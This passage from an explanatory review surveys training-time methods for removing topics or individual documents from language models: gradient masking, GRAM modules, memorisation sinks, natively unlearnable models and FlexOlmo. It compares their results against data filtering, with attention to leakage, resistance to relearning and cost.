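Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model retains from unlabelled target text after removal. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage was at most about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But two languages are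 much easier to separate than subjects like medicine and dangerous biology.

The effect is better supported than its explanation. When Shilov and colleagues switched off the masking and compared gradients, the reserved weights received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone does not explain why so little Spanish leaked. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did not find such a strong separation in small exploratory experiments, and describes its own evidence for absorption as weak.

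### Results against data filtering

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which drops only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For the same performance on general topics, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and its performance on the neighbouring subjects fell between theirs. Masking probably worked better because articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology, which the weak filter leaves in and the strict filter removes along with the rest of those articles.

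They then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after weak filtering, and 350 after either strict filtering or masking. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly weaker in general. When the researchers instead retrained a weakly filtered model that they had stopped early to match the masked model's general performance, the two relearning curves met in the later stages. The result supports the claim that masking resists relearning about as well as filtering, but not the claim that it resists better.

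*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each topic to every feed-forward block. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch the modules on and off in any combination after one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

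The removal score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which it predicts the topic equally well, so 1 means no removal. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering gave similar results. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed topics and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM also stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but these tests used complete labels and only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.

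### Weights for individual documents

These designs don't help a woman who wants her phone number removed, since no developer would have reserved weights for it. Other designs assign weights to every document or data source, so the developer doesn't have to predict what people will want removed.

#### Memorisation sinks

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first examined why removing memorised text after training is difficult. They trained small models on 100 stories repeated 128 times, and in one version they attached random strings of tokens to the stories. Switching off neurons chosen by integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively but worked poorly on the stories. They concluded that models memorise natural text partly with the same components they use for language in general.

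Their alternative divides the feed-forward neurons into shared neurons, which are active for all text, and a pool of neurons called sinks. Each text has an identifier that determines which sinks are active whenever the model trains on it. The shared neurons learn details of a repeated text but partly lose them when training on other texts changes the same weights. Fewer texts change any given sink, so the details last longer there. Once the sinks predict the text well, the remaining training error is small, so the shared neurons learn little more from it. After training, the developer switches off all the sinks.

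In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Performance on new stories stayed close to that of ordinarily trained models, so the models still benefited from the repetition. But much memorisation can remain. In the small-scale test, the loss on the repeated stories rose to only about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. The method tolerated inconsistent identifiers in up to 10% of repetitions, but it isolated much less at 50%. It also removes memorised text in general, so it can't remove one document and keep another.

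#### Natively unlearnable models

The same team added that option a year later in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), which gives every source its own random but fixed set of sinks. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were active for any one article. To forget an article, the system switches from that article's sinks to those of the most similar other article.

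The researchers compared the unlearned model with a model retrained without the target articles. The unlearned model lost the facts that the retrained model could not recall, but kept those that appeared in other articles. When applied to an ordinary model, NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. On four general benchmarks, the new design averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model 55.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

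In another 1-billion-parameter model, the source to forget was the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned them at about the same speed as a model that had never been trained on them. Ten training steps were enough to reverse the unlearning done by NPO.

These are the best results so far for removing single documents, but the information is still in the weights. Anyone who has the model and the list of selections can turn the article's sinks back on. The developer can permanently set those sinks to zero, but other articles use them too. Each sink is active for 1 article in 80, or about 75,000 articles. At that rate, permanently deleting 55 articles would erase about half the sinks in every layer. In the reported tests, selections were switched off, and no long series of permanent deletions was tried.

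#### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates data by whole collections. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several feed-forward blocks and a router selects which ones process each token. Every data owner starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains one additional expert on private data. The experts are then combined into a single model without joint training.

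Dropping an expert removes its collection completely, because no other part of the model has trained on that data. This restores SISA's guarantee for whole collections. If the woman's page is in a large private collection, though, the owner has to retrain that collection's expert without the page, just as SISA retrains a shard. The guarantee also doesn't cover the public data, or a fact that also appears in someone else's collection.

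The largest version has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. Adding experts for seven collections, including news, code and Reddit posts, improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tasks. The combined model also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so keeping the collections apart did not reduce general ability in that comparison.

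### What the developer has to know in advance

The usual criticism of these methods is that removal requests arrive after training. This applies to topic-level routing, because reserving weights for virology doesn't help a developer when a court orders the removal of a novel. Absorption allows the labels to be incomplete, but someone still has to name the topic and label part of the text.

Source-level designs need less foresight because the developer only has to decide where one source ends and the next begins, and can generate each source's selection of sinks automatically. But the boundaries limit what the developer can remove later. If each publisher is one source, forgetting a single article means forgetting everything from that publisher. Ghosal and colleagues list requests that do not match a source as an open problem.

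The woman's number doesn't match a single source either, because it appears on four pages. Shared neurons are meant to learn what several sources have in common, so they may learn the number. Switching off one page's neurons would then leave the number in place, as would retraining without that page. Switching off the neurons for all four pages might also leave it in place, whereas retraining without all four would remove it. The Wikipedia experiment does not test this case. Grouping near-copies into one source before training should help, if the developer can find them.

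### What separation costs

Training the shared weights on more text improves the model but may also let more of the target leak into them. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, half of the batches on a removable topic also updated the shared weights, because blocking all such updates would have weakened the model on that topic when its module was on.

Ghosal and colleagues (2025) also tried a strict separation, in which repeated text could change only one group of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other text could change only the remaining neurons. The model learned more slowly and ended with clearly higher loss on new text. Removing the memorisation neurons raised the loss further, because the other neurons had come to depend on them even though the two groups never trained on the same text. The researchers call this dependence co-adaptation.

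Selective gradient masking avoids the worst of both problems. Most text has no label and trains all the weights, while the safe text trains the model with the reserved weights turned off. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, masking needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The extra computation costs little for a 254-million-parameter model but could cost a lot for a large commercial one.

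Some targets may also be impossible to separate well, such as the knowledge of virology needed to develop both vaccines and weapons. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limit of any method that removes abilities.

### Models that already exist

Ordinary pretraining spreads a model's knowledge over unlabelled weights, and none of these methods can separate it afterwards. They can still control what the model learns next. FlexOlmo adds experts to a finished public model, LACUNA applies gradient masks while continuing the pretraining of existing models, and Ward and colleagues route updates into small networks added on top of frozen ones. A company that fine-tunes a public model on its staff records could keep those records in a removable part, but it could not isolate what the model had already learned about its staff from the web.

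By late 2026, FlexOlmo was the largest of these models, at 37 billion parameters. Gradient routing had been used on existing models with added networks, of up to 32 billion parameters in fine-tuning and 8 billion in reinforcement learning. The largest model pretrained from scratch with gradient routing had 5 billion. The largest model with memorisation sinks had 1.7 billion, and the largest natively unlearnable model had 1 billion. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive later stages such as instruction tuning, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for memorisation sinks.
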